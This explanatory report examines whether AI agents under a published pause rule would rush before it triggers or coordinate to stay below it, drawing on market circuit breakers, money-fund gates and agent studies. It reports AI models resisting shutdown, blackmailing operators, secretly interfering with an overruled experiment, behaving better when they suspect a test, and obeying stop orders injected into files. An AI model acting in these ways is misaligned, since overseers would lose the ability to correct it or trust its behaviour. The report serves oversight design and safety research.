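The US rule next halted trading in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic drove share prices down. On 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent and trading stopped for 15 minutes. The index never reached the second threshold, a 13 percent fall. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, after bad news overnight, so anyone on the exchange had very little time to rush.

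In *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, an article for a finance centre at MIT, Kodres observes that prices seemed to accelerate towards the threshold and takes this as a sign of a magnet effect. Acceleration alone can't establish that, as the coin-toss market shows, and Kodres acknowledges that a comparison without the rule was difficult. The article also quotes the New York Stock Exchange's account of what happened after the halts. On three of the days, the market stayed near the 7 percent level for most of the remaining session. On 16 March it did so until noon, but later fell further and closed about 12 percent down, roughly a percentage point short of the second level. There was no second halt, though this was the nearest the market came to repeating 1997.

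*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a paper by the World Federation of Exchanges, reached the opposite conclusion. According to Global Trading, the paper mainly found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased once trading resumed. It also found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The federation represents the exchanges that run such rules, and its chief executive cited the paper as evidence that the US halts work well. The paper compares companies near the bottom of the S&P 500 with companies just outside it, which helps to show whether index funds made a difference. But the halts covered both groups, so the comparison can't show how people would have traded without a halt.

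Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine market halts in six countries that month. They fitted curves to the trading before each halt and found that prices moved faster and traders behaved more alike as it approached. In most of the nine cases, trading volume fell. Because they worked backward from halts that did happen, their results may include some of the acceleration that appears even in the coin-toss market. The drop in volume is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that prices moved quickly because people who would normally have traded had stopped, leaving fewer offers to buy.

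### Limits on single stocks

Exchanges restrict trading in single stocks far more often, so researchers have thousands of cases to study. Many exchanges use price limits, which bar trades beyond a certain price that day but leave the market open. Cho and three colleagues (2003) studied these limits on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, using intraday prices from the late 1990s and a statistical model that allows for changing volatility. They found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that prices accelerated towards the lower limit.

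Traders may rush towards an upper price limit for reasons other than fear of being unable to trade. Sifat and Mohamad describe research by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2019), unrelated to the circuit-breaker model in the previous section, in which large investors wanted Chinese stocks to reach their upper limit, so they pushed the prices up to it and sold the next day. Some AI agents could similarly benefit when a pause stops the others, and an overseer who considered only agents' fear of being stopped would overlook them.

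Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 short trading interruptions in single stocks on two European exchanges. As the threshold approached, trading became slower and less aggressive, and volatility declined. Falling prices even began to recover before the interruption. The results were similar whether high-frequency trading, in which computers place orders within fractions of a second, was common or rare, and whether or not the exchange disclosed the limits. Because the sample includes only interruptions that happened, acceleration should have been easier to find, so the slowdown is fairly strong evidence against a rush.

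Studies of Chinese price limits disagree even when they cover the same exchanges and years. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets*, examined all ordinary Chinese shares from 2000 to 2011, most of which could rise or fall no more than 10 percent from the previous close. For each day on which a stock hit its limit, they used every trade up to that moment to estimate how likely the next trade was to move the price closer to the limit. They found that price movements lost momentum near both limits, and more so near the lower one. Wu and colleagues (2017) studied stocks on the same two exchanges over the same 12 years, and Sifat and Mohamad list their study among those that find a magnet effect. It used a different statistical method, so the conflicting results may be due as much to the choice of method as to what traders did.

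A pause rule for AI agents would usually count actions, so changes in the amount of trading are more relevant to it than changes in price.

| Study | Market | Trading as the trigger approached |
|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and Kavajecz | Whole US market, 1997 | More and larger orders to sell |
| Jian and colleagues | Whole Chinese market, 2016 | Volume rose |
| Global Trading, on the exchanges' federation | Whole US market, 2020 | Less aggressive |
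| Dong and colleagues | Whole markets in six countries, 2020 | Volume fell in most cases |
| Clapham | Single stocks, Europe | Activity slowed |
| Wan and colleagues | Single stocks, China | Average trade became smaller |

In the last four rows, a threshold on the amount of trading would have become less likely to trigger as the halt approached, even where prices were moving faster. So an overseer can't assume that every reported magnet effect in prices means agents would rush toward a threshold on their number of actions.

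### Money market funds

The closest match to a pause rule with a published trigger is a set of rules that the SEC adopted in 2014 for some money market funds. Money market funds collect cash from companies and households, lend it for short periods, and let investors withdraw on any business day. The rules covered prime funds, which lend mainly to banks and companies, and funds that lend to state and local governments. A fund's weekly liquid assets are cash, government securities and other holdings that it can turn into cash within five business days. If these fell below 30 percent of its total assets, the fund could charge investors up to 2 percent for withdrawing. It could also put up a gate, which stopped withdrawals for up to ten business days.

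Each fund had to publish its level of liquid assets daily, so investors could see how close it was to the trigger. Their withdrawals could also move it closer. If a fund with 40 percent of its assets in liquid form paid withdrawals from those assets, it would fall below 30 percent once investors had taken out about 14 percent of its total assets.

In the notation of the previous section, c was tiny because an investor who left early gave up only a little interest. L was a 2 percent charge or two weeks without the money, possibly in the middle of a crisis. Even a small chance of a fee or gate was therefore a reason to leave. *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (2014), a theoretical paper by Cipriani and three colleagues, had already shown that the possibility of a gate can itself start a run.

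In two weeks of March 2020, investors withdrew about $100 billion from prime money market funds that serve institutions, roughly 30 percent of those funds' assets. Li, Li, Macchiavelli and Zhou (2021), in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, found heavier withdrawals from funds whose liquid assets were closer to the 30 percent threshold below which a fund could impose fees or gates. They concluded that the prospect of these restrictions had made the run worse, although no fund imposed them. The run subsided after the Federal Reserve announced a lending programme to support the funds.

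A fund with few liquid assets is also more likely to have trouble paying its investors, which gives them a reason to leave under any rules. Investors took about $300 billion out of prime funds in one week of September 2008, when there were no such fees or gates. Avalos and Xia, writing for the Bank for International Settlements in 2021, found that funds with large investors suffered the worst withdrawals in March 2020, regardless of their liquid assets. The threshold probably made the run worse, but it's unlikely to have been the only cause.

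Fund managers also responded to the threshold. To stay above 30 percent, some sold longer-term holdings in a falling market instead of using the liquid assets held to meet withdrawals. The same published threshold thus led investors to rush out before the trigger and managers to try to stay on the safe side of it, the two responses that an overseer of AI agents has to worry about.

In 2023 the SEC abolished the gates and ended the link between liquid assets and fees. Institutional prime funds must now generally charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5 percent of their assets in a day. This trigger is also published, but investors who withdraw that day pay the fee, so joining a rush is no longer a sure way to avoid it. Those who leave the day before still pay nothing. In the earlier notation, the change raised q, the chance that the pause catches those who act early.

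### What separates the cases with a rush from those without

The strongest signs of rushing appear where people stood to lose access for a long time. The second halt in 1997 and the 7 percent level in China both ended the trading day, and a fund's gate could last two weeks. The US halts of March 2020 lasted 15 minutes, and the European interruptions were also short. This fits the idea that a larger L encourages people to act early, although the size of the shock and the kind of investor also varied.

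The spacing of the levels seems to matter for the same reason. The level that closed the market for the day was only 2 percentage points beyond the first level in China, and about 2.6 points beyond it in New York in 1997, so traders nearing the first level had to consider that they might soon be shut out for the rest of the day. In the US in 2020, the market closed for the day at 20 percent, 13 points beyond the first level. The markets with closely spaced levels were also the ones where the second halt ended the day, so we can't tell from this evidence whether the length of the halts or the spacing mattered more.

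Whether a halt covers the whole market or a single stock is a less reliable guide to whether traders will rush. A trader who can't sell one stock may be able to sell something similar, which makes L smaller. Sifat and Mohamad report weaker evidence of a magnet effect for futures, which they note have close substitutes. But Cho and colleagues found acceleration with limits on single stocks, and the money market gates applied to one fund at a time. Alternatives can even speed up a run, since an investor can easily move cash from a fund near its trigger to a safer one.

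The spacing between pause levels could have a large effect in the running example. With c = 1 and L = 10, rushing becomes worthwhile for the other agents once about 240 are rushing. The overseer might add a second level just above the first, which stops all work for the rest of the day and makes each agent caught by it lose another 100. If three in ten first pauses lead to the second, the expected loss from being caught by the first rises from 10 to 40. Rushing is then worthwhile once the chance of a pause exceeds 2.5 percent, which is barely above the ordinary rate of false pauses, and it takes only about 14 rushing agents to reach that point.

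## How today's AI agents behave near a limit they know about

No published experiment seems to have told AI agents about a pause rule and measured whether they hurried to finish before it took effect. The nearest evidence comes from single agents that have their own limit, such as a deadline, and from agents that are ordered to stop. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a review, describes a similar gap in the wider literature. Some researchers measure whether agents stop when they should, and others measure whether agents act outside their assigned task, but none of the studies it covers measures both. A study of rushing would need to measure both, because it concerns what an agent does to the outside world when a stop is approaching.

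The table compares a pause rule with the situations that researchers have studied.

| Situation | Does the agent know beforehand? | Is the stop certain? | What brings it closer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause rule | Yes | No | The activity of all the agents |
| Budget of text or steps | Usually | Yes, once the budget runs out | The agent's own work |
| Deadline | Yes | Yes | The clock |
| Announced shutdown | Yes | Yes, unless the agent interferes | The operator's schedule or the agent's next step |
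| Sudden order to stop | No | Only if someone enforces it | The operator |

Budgets and deadlines most resemble a pause rule the agent knows about, because the agent can change its behaviour before it reaches the limit. A sudden order to pause leaves no time for that, so it mainly tests what an agent does once a pause has begun.

### Budgets and deadlines

A language model's context window is the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle at once, and a long job can fill it. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes what happened when Cognition switched its coding agent, Devin, to a new model from Anthropic. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 approached the end of its window, it began to summarise its progress and to settle on fixes more quickly. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it had plenty of room left, because it consistently underestimated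 how many tokens remained. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the name doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

Telling the model at the start of the prompt not to wrap up early wasn't enough, so Cognition had to repeat the reminder at the end. Cognition got better results by switching on a version of the model with a million-token window but still stopping it at 200,000 tokens. The shortcuts then disappeared, so the model had apparently been responding to the limit it expected rather than the actual one. This is the clearest case of an agent hurrying before a limit, though it is one company's account of one product and gives no failure rates.

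Hurrying of this kind might not set off a pause rule, because an agent that skips checks and hands in its work early may take fewer actions in total. Cognition also noticed that the model ran many operations at once when its context window was nearly empty and became more cautious as the window filled. If agents behaved like that before a pause, the overseer would count fewer outward actions while the quality of the work got worse.

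Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, studied the same behaviour under controlled conditions. They gave six models 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. The solutions took between 7 and 4,095 moves, and all fitted within the models' token limits. A panel of other models read each attempt and looked for claims that the task was too long to complete. By this measure, giving up over a supposed lack of room accounted for 73 percent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, 66 percent of DeepSeek R1's and 42 percent of Kimi K2 Thinking's. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that troubled Cognition, the figure was 11 percent.

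Models that expressed this worry overestimated the tokens they had used by about 24 percent, while the others underestimated by 19 percent. Igbinedion and colleagues think the overestimate causes models to give up. But they asked for the estimate only after the model had finished, so a model might have given a high number because it had just struggled. When models that expressed the worry did solve the puzzle, they used 54 percent more tokens than the others, so they did not seem to be rushing. Further training on solutions free of this worry cut its frequency by more than half.

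More recent models also act well before they reach a limit, but a simple instruction can change the timing. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) covers agents that can compact their context, replacing their working history with a shorter version to free up space. When told to consider compacting only once 85 percent of the budget was in use, the model Kimi typically waited until 84 percent. Without the instruction, it first compacted at 29 percent. DeepSeek compacted at 83 percent with the instruction and at 40 percent without it. Claude Opus almost never compacted with the instruction, but did so at 16 percent without it. In one test, Kimi processed 41 percent fewer tokens when it managed its own context, so compacting early may be less wasteful than it looks. But keeping less context can have drawbacks, so the saving doesn't show that acting early was the better choice.

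A stated limit can also lead agents to continue for longer. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), researchers gave agents an information source that kept failing and told them how many steps they had. Agents typically answered at the eighth step when given 8 and at the sixteenth when given 16, by which point they had called the broken source about twice as many times with no more success. These agents treated the limit as an amount to use up. Under a pause rule, that habit would push activity towards the threshold even if no agent feared a pause.

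Results for time limits are mixed. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models under time pressure cut their reasoning short and gave wrong answers. But in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), stating a deadline once had little effect on negotiations between agents. A short reminder at every turn that the deadline was near and the agent should act with urgency worked better than a countdown in seconds, even though the reminder didn't include the time left. An overseer may therefore see no reaction after mentioning a pause rule once, but may cause agents to rush by repeating warnings as the total rises.

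Agents are also poor at judging how close they are to a limit. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict, at each step, how much more of their budget they would need. The accuracy of these predictions correlated only weakly with how well the agents did the tasks (about 0.35). The total under a pause rule should be even harder to judge, because it depends on hundreds of other agents. In the running example, with c = 1 and L = 10, rushing breaks even at an average total of 8,720, so an agent that overestimated the usual 8,000 by 9 percent would find rushing worthwhile. If it overestimated by 24 percent, an error as large as the worried models made about their tokens, it would put the chance of a pause at 47 percent instead of 2.3 percent.

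### Orders to shut down

The best-known shutdown experiment comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risks of AI. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and answered further questions in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Instructing the models in the prompt to comply with shutdown requests lowered the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction outranked all others lowered its rate to 2 percent.

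Thorstad thinks people have read too much into these figures. They come from a single task in which continuing did no harm, and one of the 13 models accounted for most of the resistance that remained after an instruction to comply. He also cites a follow-up in which Google DeepMind researchers told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen. Resistance fell to zero and stayed there even when the researchers added that a more capable system would replace the model. This evidence suggests the models were mostly trying to finish the task. That is still a problem for an overseer, because an agent trying to finish its task has a reason to rush.

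In Anthropic's June 2025 study of agentic misalignment, models working for a fictional company learned that they were about to be shut down and found compromising information about the person responsible. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed that person in 96 percent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 percent, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 in 80 percent, and DeepSeek R1 in 79 percent. The models knew the shutdown was coming and acted first, so the timing resembles that of a pause rule, but little else does. An agent that expects a two-hour pause loses far less than one that expects permanent replacement, and in the running example, no manager decides whether the pause goes ahead.

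The largest and most recent test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), used recordings of agents doing ordinary programming tasks. It inserted an order to stop at various points and had seven models continue from there, 63,000 times in all. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the order was genuine. Models failed to comply in 0.8 and 3.6 percent of cases on two sets of benchmark tasks, and in 1.4 percent on recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any one set, at 11.7 percent. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3 percent on any set.

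Some of the agents' stated reasons involve rushing. Kimi K3, for example, treated an order to stop as a deadline. Told that it had used 95 percent of its token budget and must stop at once, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The need to hurry was the main stated reason in only about 15 of the 63,000 cases, judging by the published percentages, though many agents gave no reason. Agents more often said that the work was nearly done. On one benchmark, they also disobeyed more often late in a task than early (1.2 percent against 0.3 percent), as one would expect if the pause loss grows with the work already done. On the other benchmark, disobedience peaked in the middle.

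When agents had no signature to check, the reason given for the stop made a large difference. They disobeyed the token-budget notice in 20.6 percent of cases on one benchmark and 31.1 percent on the other. They disobeyed an emergency halt in the name of a human overseer in only 0.9 and 3.1 percent, although both messages ended with an order to terminate immediately. In the signed runs, agents were most obedient when told that the task had been cancelled, which leaves nothing to finish. A pause notice that reads like a budget warning may therefore be a poor choice.

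An outsider could easily halt a population of agents that readily obey stop orders. Biyani and colleagues also hid false stop orders in files that the agents read during their work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32.

Older models often ignored a stop. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, had agents check the health of a server and sent a halt message after their first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs and issued about 2.5 more commands on average. They always mentioned the halt when it appeared in the conversation but never when it appeared in the server's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 percent of runs. A milder message asking agents to limit their rate of work had no measurable effect. Software that cut the agent off worked in all 120 trials, compared with 23 percent for the request alone.

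Those results make enforcement look essential, but enforcement also gives agents a reason to rush. An agent that can ignore a pause has no need to act early, while one that the pause is certain to stop can protect its work only by acting beforehand. Tests that use sudden stop orders can't show whether an agent would do this. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their test, which would count an agent as fully obedient if it persuaded its operator never to send the order.

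### Agents that override a decision they know about

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) gives more recent evidence of agents acting before an operator's decision takes effect. In one simulated scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to a planned experiment, and the project lead overrules it and schedules the run for that evening. Each of 12 models faced this scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, and in 11 of those runs it hid what it had done. Every other model interfered at least twice but nearly always told the team.

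In a different scenario, GPT-5.5 found evidence that its user was defrauding investors. In a single run, it warned the investors even though the user had told it to stop taking actions.

Lynch and colleagues looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some, so the rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. The agents also had an ethical objection, whereas an agent trying to book a delivery before a pause would not. Still, the scheduled experiment shows that some current models can notice when a decision will take effect and use the time before then to get around it.

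### Habit, literal reading or planning

An agent might hurry before a pause because training has taught it to wrap up at any sign of a limit. Many of the systems agents work in could teach this habit. The one in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports the remaining budget each time another tenth is used, and finally sends the instruction "FINISH NOW". If the agent doesn't finish, the system submits the latest draft, which may not be the best one. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes another system that shows the remaining budget at every step. It is a guess that developers train models on many tasks like these, but such training would explain why a reminder without any information changed the negotiating agents' behavior more than a countdown did.

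Agents also pace their work in ways that don't depend on a stated limit. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), coding agents worked on programs to play computer games without being told of a budget or deadline. Agents that hadn't solved the task still tended to stop after an amount of text that varied by model, from about 102,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.3 million for GPT-5.6-Sol. To tell whether a pause rule made an agent finish early, a researcher would need to know when it finishes without one.

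A second explanation is that the agent reads its instructions literally. If its owner has told it to complete a task and the pause rule is only background information, hurrying may look like what the owner wants. The shutdown results at Palisade and Google DeepMind fit this explanation well, because clearer instructions removed nearly all the resistance. Clearer instructions don't always work as well. In one case from *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, all 13 agents reported that a check on the data had failed and then continued with an analysis that depended on it. With explicit permission to stop, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 stopped.

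The remaining possibility is that the agent works out what it would lose from a pause and acts to avoid that loss. This is the p × L > c calculation. The agent needn't be hostile to oversight to make it, since a conscientious agent might do so on its owner's behalf. An agent that meant to defeat the rule would also plan, and might hide its planning.

A test could help identify planning by keeping the wording the same and changing only how much work a pause destroys, or whether actions taken just before the pause still go through. An agent that plans should rush more when a pause destroys more work, and stop rushing when early actions gain it nothing. An agent that has merely learned to react to warnings should behave much the same in every version.

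The opposite test would change the wording and keep the stakes the same. If adding one sentence saying that the pause takes priority over the task stops the agent from rushing, the agent was probably reading its instructions literally. Rushing out of habit should be harder to stop, as it was when Cognition had to repeat its reminders, and should appear even when the agent sees urgent warnings in a setting where no pause can happen. An agent that plans to defeat the rule is the hardest case to identify, since it might obey the added sentence only while it thinks someone is watching. Identifying it requires comparing runs that it believes the overseer can see with runs that it believes are private.

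In most of the evidence so far from budgets and shutdowns, agents seem to act from habit or read instructions literally. If they do the same with pause rules, the break-even points in the running example will be a poor guide to how today's agents behave. These agents may ignore a high chance of a pause and overreact to a badly worded notice. The break-even points may predict behavior better as agents get better at estimating p and L.

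### When the agent suspects a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. An agent with this awareness might behave normally under a pause rule in a test but rush in real use. thezvi's newsletter post *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes one of the researchers behind the blackmail study, who said that when they asked Claude to judge whether the scenario was real, it blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs it judged real and 6.5 percent of those it judged a test. If a model with those two rates recognised nine in ten tests, it would blackmail in about 11 percent of tests overall, a fifth of its rate in situations it took to be real.

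Anthropic reported in May 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on that evaluation, meaning no blackmail. But Anthropic declined to report full results for these scenarios in the Haiku 4.5 system card (its published account of the model's tests), which is quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, so the company didn't trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Better training may well have removed the blackmail, but a model that had only learned to recognise the scenario would also get a perfect score.

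Awareness of being tested can distort results in the other direction too. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which secretly interfered more often than any other model, also remarked most often that it might be in a test, doing so in 12 of its 20 runs. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. Even if awareness influenced the result, a run with interference shows that the model is capable of it. A run without interference doesn't show whether the agent accepts pauses or behaves well only when observed.

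A test of a pause rule would be hard to disguise. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. Benchmark tasks scored above 0.9 even before the stop order appeared. Sessions with real developers averaged 0.43 before it and 0.79 after, so the stop order was the main sign of a test in those sessions. (The two models also gave high estimates for real use, averaging 0.81 on a separate set of transcripts.) An announcement that all agents will halt when their total passes 10,000 would look just as odd to an agent that had never worked under such a rule, but less odd to one whose records showed several past pauses. Behaviour in an established system is therefore better evidence than behaviour in a first trial.

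## Whether many agents can keep their total below the trigger

To stay just below a trigger, agents have to give up some of the work they wanted to do. This is simplest when one actor controls the entire measured quantity, the case where bunching is best documented.

### Depositors and firms

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers make smaller deposits to avoid the report. Bank examiners call this structuring. The examiners' manual of the FFIEC, a council of US banking regulators, applies the term even if the customer spreads the money over several banks and days and never exceeds $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. Structuring is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

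French firms do something similar, but legally. Many French labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and far more firms have 49 employees than 50. Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate that the cost of these laws to a firm is equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. A firm that would otherwise employ 52 people can avoid that cost by employing 49. A firm that would otherwise employ 200 would lose far more by staying that small than it would save. The firms that limit their size to avoid the laws are therefore mostly those that would otherwise be slightly over the threshold, which is why they cluster just below it.

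The depositor and the firm each know their own figure, control it and get the full benefit of staying below the line. An agent under a pause rule controls perhaps a thousandth of the total and may not be able to see the rest. If it holds back, it bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with every other agent.

### Ten actions each

Suppose each of the 1,000 agents in the running example now wants to take 12 actions an hour, for a total of 12,000. The pause still begins at the end of any hour with more than 10,000 actions. Each agent gains 1 from every action it takes and loses 20 from every pause.

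If each agent takes ten actions, the total is exactly 10,000 and there is no pause. An agent that took an eleventh would gain 1 and lose 20, and an agent that took only nine would lose 1 and gain nothing. No agent can do better by changing its own choice alone, so the equal split is stable in the sense used earlier, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

Many other splits are stable too. If 500 agents take 12 actions each and the other 500 take eight, the total is again 10,000, and an agent with eight would still lose by taking a ninth. The equal split has the advantage of being a focal point, a choice so obvious that each agent expects the others to make it. An agent that knows the limit and the number of agents can work out its share by division, without exchanging messages. Matching choices in this way is called tacit coordination.

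There is also a bad stable outcome, in which everyone takes 12. The pause is then certain, and each agent ends up with 12 − 20, or −8, instead of 10. No agent can prevent the pause alone, because the total would still be 11,988 if one agent stopped completely. *Collective risk-taking in the commons* (Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2019) calls outcomes of this kind "dreadful" equilibria, in a model where people claim shares of a common resource and get nothing if the claims exceed it. The group could escape a dreadful equilibrium by cutting back together, but nobody gains by doing so alone.

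### What upsets the equal split

Real agents rarely all want the same amount. Suppose half want eight actions and half want 16, so that the total demand is still 12,000. If nobody takes more than ten, the total is only 9,000, and the busy agents miss out on 1,000 actions they could have taken. The busy agents might think it fairer for everyone to cut back in proportion, which would leave each of them with 13. If they do this while the less busy agents take their full eight, as the equal split allows, the total is 10,500 and the pause begins. Each group has followed a reasonable rule that favors it. Bochet and colleagues cite earlier bargaining research by Roth in which many disagreements arose this way, because each side preferred the focal point that served its own interests.

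The division also requires the agents to know how many of them there are. If 1,000 agents believe there are only 900, each will take 11 actions and the total will be 11,000. Even if the original agents counted correctly, newcomers can push the total past the trigger. If 50 agents join and everyone takes ten actions, the total is 10,500. If the original split left no slack, one action by one new agent is enough to trigger the pause.

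Random variation is a bigger problem than any of these, because it removes the reason to hold back. An agent gains 1 from an extra action and loses 20 from a pause, so the action is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a pause by less than 5 percentage points. When the total is exactly 10,000, one more action raises that chance from zero to 100 percent. Now suppose the agents can't control their counts perfectly, perhaps because a failed message sometimes has to be sent again. If each agent's count varies independently with a standard deviation of just one action, the total has a standard deviation of about 32, and one more action raises the chance of a pause by at most 1.3 percentage points. Every agent then does better by taking all 12 actions, which makes a pause practically certain.

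The equal split can survive only if the standard deviation of the total is below about eight actions, which is less than 0.1% of 10,000. In the running example, the standard deviation is 1,000.

Agents that could see a live count wouldn't need to predict the total. They could work at their normal combined rate of 200 actions a minute, reach 10,000 after 50 minutes and stop, since each would know that its next action would start the pause. Each agent would still have a reason to hurry, because the actions would go to whichever agents took them first. *Sequential Requests from Randomly Distributed Shared Resources* describes experiments in which people made requests one after another, knowing what earlier players had requested but not the exact size of the pool. Their place in the order consistently affected how much they requested.

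This method fails when the agents' information is late. If the display is one minute behind, the agents will have taken 10,200 actions by the time it shows 10,000. They could all stop when it shows 9,800, but only if each agent knew the length of the delay and expected the others to allow for it.

### Experiments with people

Economists and psychologists have studied similar problems in small groups of people who all know the threshold. In many of these experiments, players have to contribute enough money to reach a target. Agents facing a limit on activity instead have to give up enough actions to stay below it. In the example, they must together give up 2,000 of the 12,000 actions they want, or two each if they share the reduction equally.

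In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, players could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 each, they kept whatever they hadn't contributed. If it fell short, they lost the rest of their money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version. Most groups fell short, and even when the risk was 90 percent, only about half reached the target.

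Groups facing the lower risks had nothing to gain on average from reaching the target, so their failures don't show that coordination is difficult. A player who contributes an equal share in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of €20 when the risk is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. At 90 percent the average falls to €4, so only that version resembles a pause that is much worse for the agents than the restraint needed to avoid it.

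*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (Wang, Jusup and colleagues, 2020) reports on a version of this game played by 351 students in groups of three, seven and 11. Some groups could answer up to five yes/no questions between rounds about whether they were satisfied with progress and expected to succeed. These groups succeeded more often at every size, but larger groups still failed more often than smaller ones. Among groups of 11, the success rate rose from about 10 to about 20 percent, but there were only eight such groups in each condition, so the difference may come from a single group. Two repeats, one in northern China and one with people from 33 countries, gave nearly the same success rates. The risk of loss was 50 percent throughout, and this weak threat may explain some of the failures.

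*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports much better results with groups of ten, whose incentives are closer to those in the pause example. Players bought poker chips for a common pool, and everyone lost about €15 if the pool held fewer than 150 chips. If everyone else bought an equal share of 15 chips, a player could save about €1 by buying 14, but then everyone in the group would lose the €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and made nonbinding pledges of how many chips they would contribute. Of 20 groups, 18 reached the target. About half of the players contributed exactly 15 chips, and 98 percent contributed at least as many as they had pledged.

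| Experiment | Group size | Communication | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milinski and colleagues, 90 percent risk | 6 | None | About half |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 | None | Just over 50 percent |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 | Yes/no answers | Over 90 percent |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | None | Over 30 percent |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 | Yes/no answers | 60 percent |
| Wang and colleagues | 11 | None | About 10 percent |
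| Wang and colleagues | 11 | Yes/no answers | About 20 percent |
| Barrett and Dannenberg | 10 | Pledges | 18 of 20 |

In Barrett and Dannenberg's two failed groups, one person contributed far less than promised. That is two people out of 200. If one agent in 100 behaved like this and the others left no slack, a group of ten would succeed about 90 percent of the time, but a population of 1,000 would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. (Barrett and Dannenberg also tested an uncertain threshold, and cooperation collapsed, which bears on whether an overseer should draw the threshold at random.)

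Very small groups of people can keep their total within a limit without exchanging messages. In one version of Bochet and colleagues' experiment, groups of three strangers claimed shares of a resource that had a 99 percent chance of being 24 units. Their claims added up to exactly 24 in 79 percent of rounds.

Unequal circumstances make it harder to agree on shares. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* used Milinski's game but started players with between €20 and €60. Players with less money contributed a larger fraction of it than those with more. This suggests that the agents with the most work to do won't necessarily cut back the most.

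A large population can also have an advantage if its agents leave a small margin. In *How Many of Us Are There?*, de Kwaadsteniet, van Dijk and colleagues (2008) asked students to request coins from a pool of 500 that each shared with four others. The students couldn't communicate, and nobody got anything if the requests totaled more than 500. The average request was about 95 coins, just below the equal share of 100, with a standard deviation of about 22. A thousand agents that behaved like this under the limit of 10,000 would take 9.5 actions each on average. If they varied independently, their differences would mostly cancel out, so the total would be about 9,500 with a standard deviation of only 70, and a pause would almost never happen.

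In a second experiment by de Kwaadsteniet and colleagues, the average request was 100.6 coins. On the same scale, the agents' total would average about 10,060 and exceed the limit roughly four times in five. The difference between the two averages would hardly matter in a group of five, but it could decide whether 1,000 agents exceed the limit. This matters most for copies of one model, which may all share the same small bias.

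### Separate goals and a common goal

A margin of 500 actions is also tempting to use, because an agent that knew of it could take two more actions at no risk. Whether the margin lasts depends on whose losses each agent counts.

Agents with separate goals each weigh only their own completed actions and their own loss from a pause. They face a free-rider problem, because each can benefit from the others' restraint without holding back itself. Agents with a common goal weigh the gains and losses of the whole population, so none of them gains by leaving the restraint to others. They still have to work out how much to cut back and which of them should do it.

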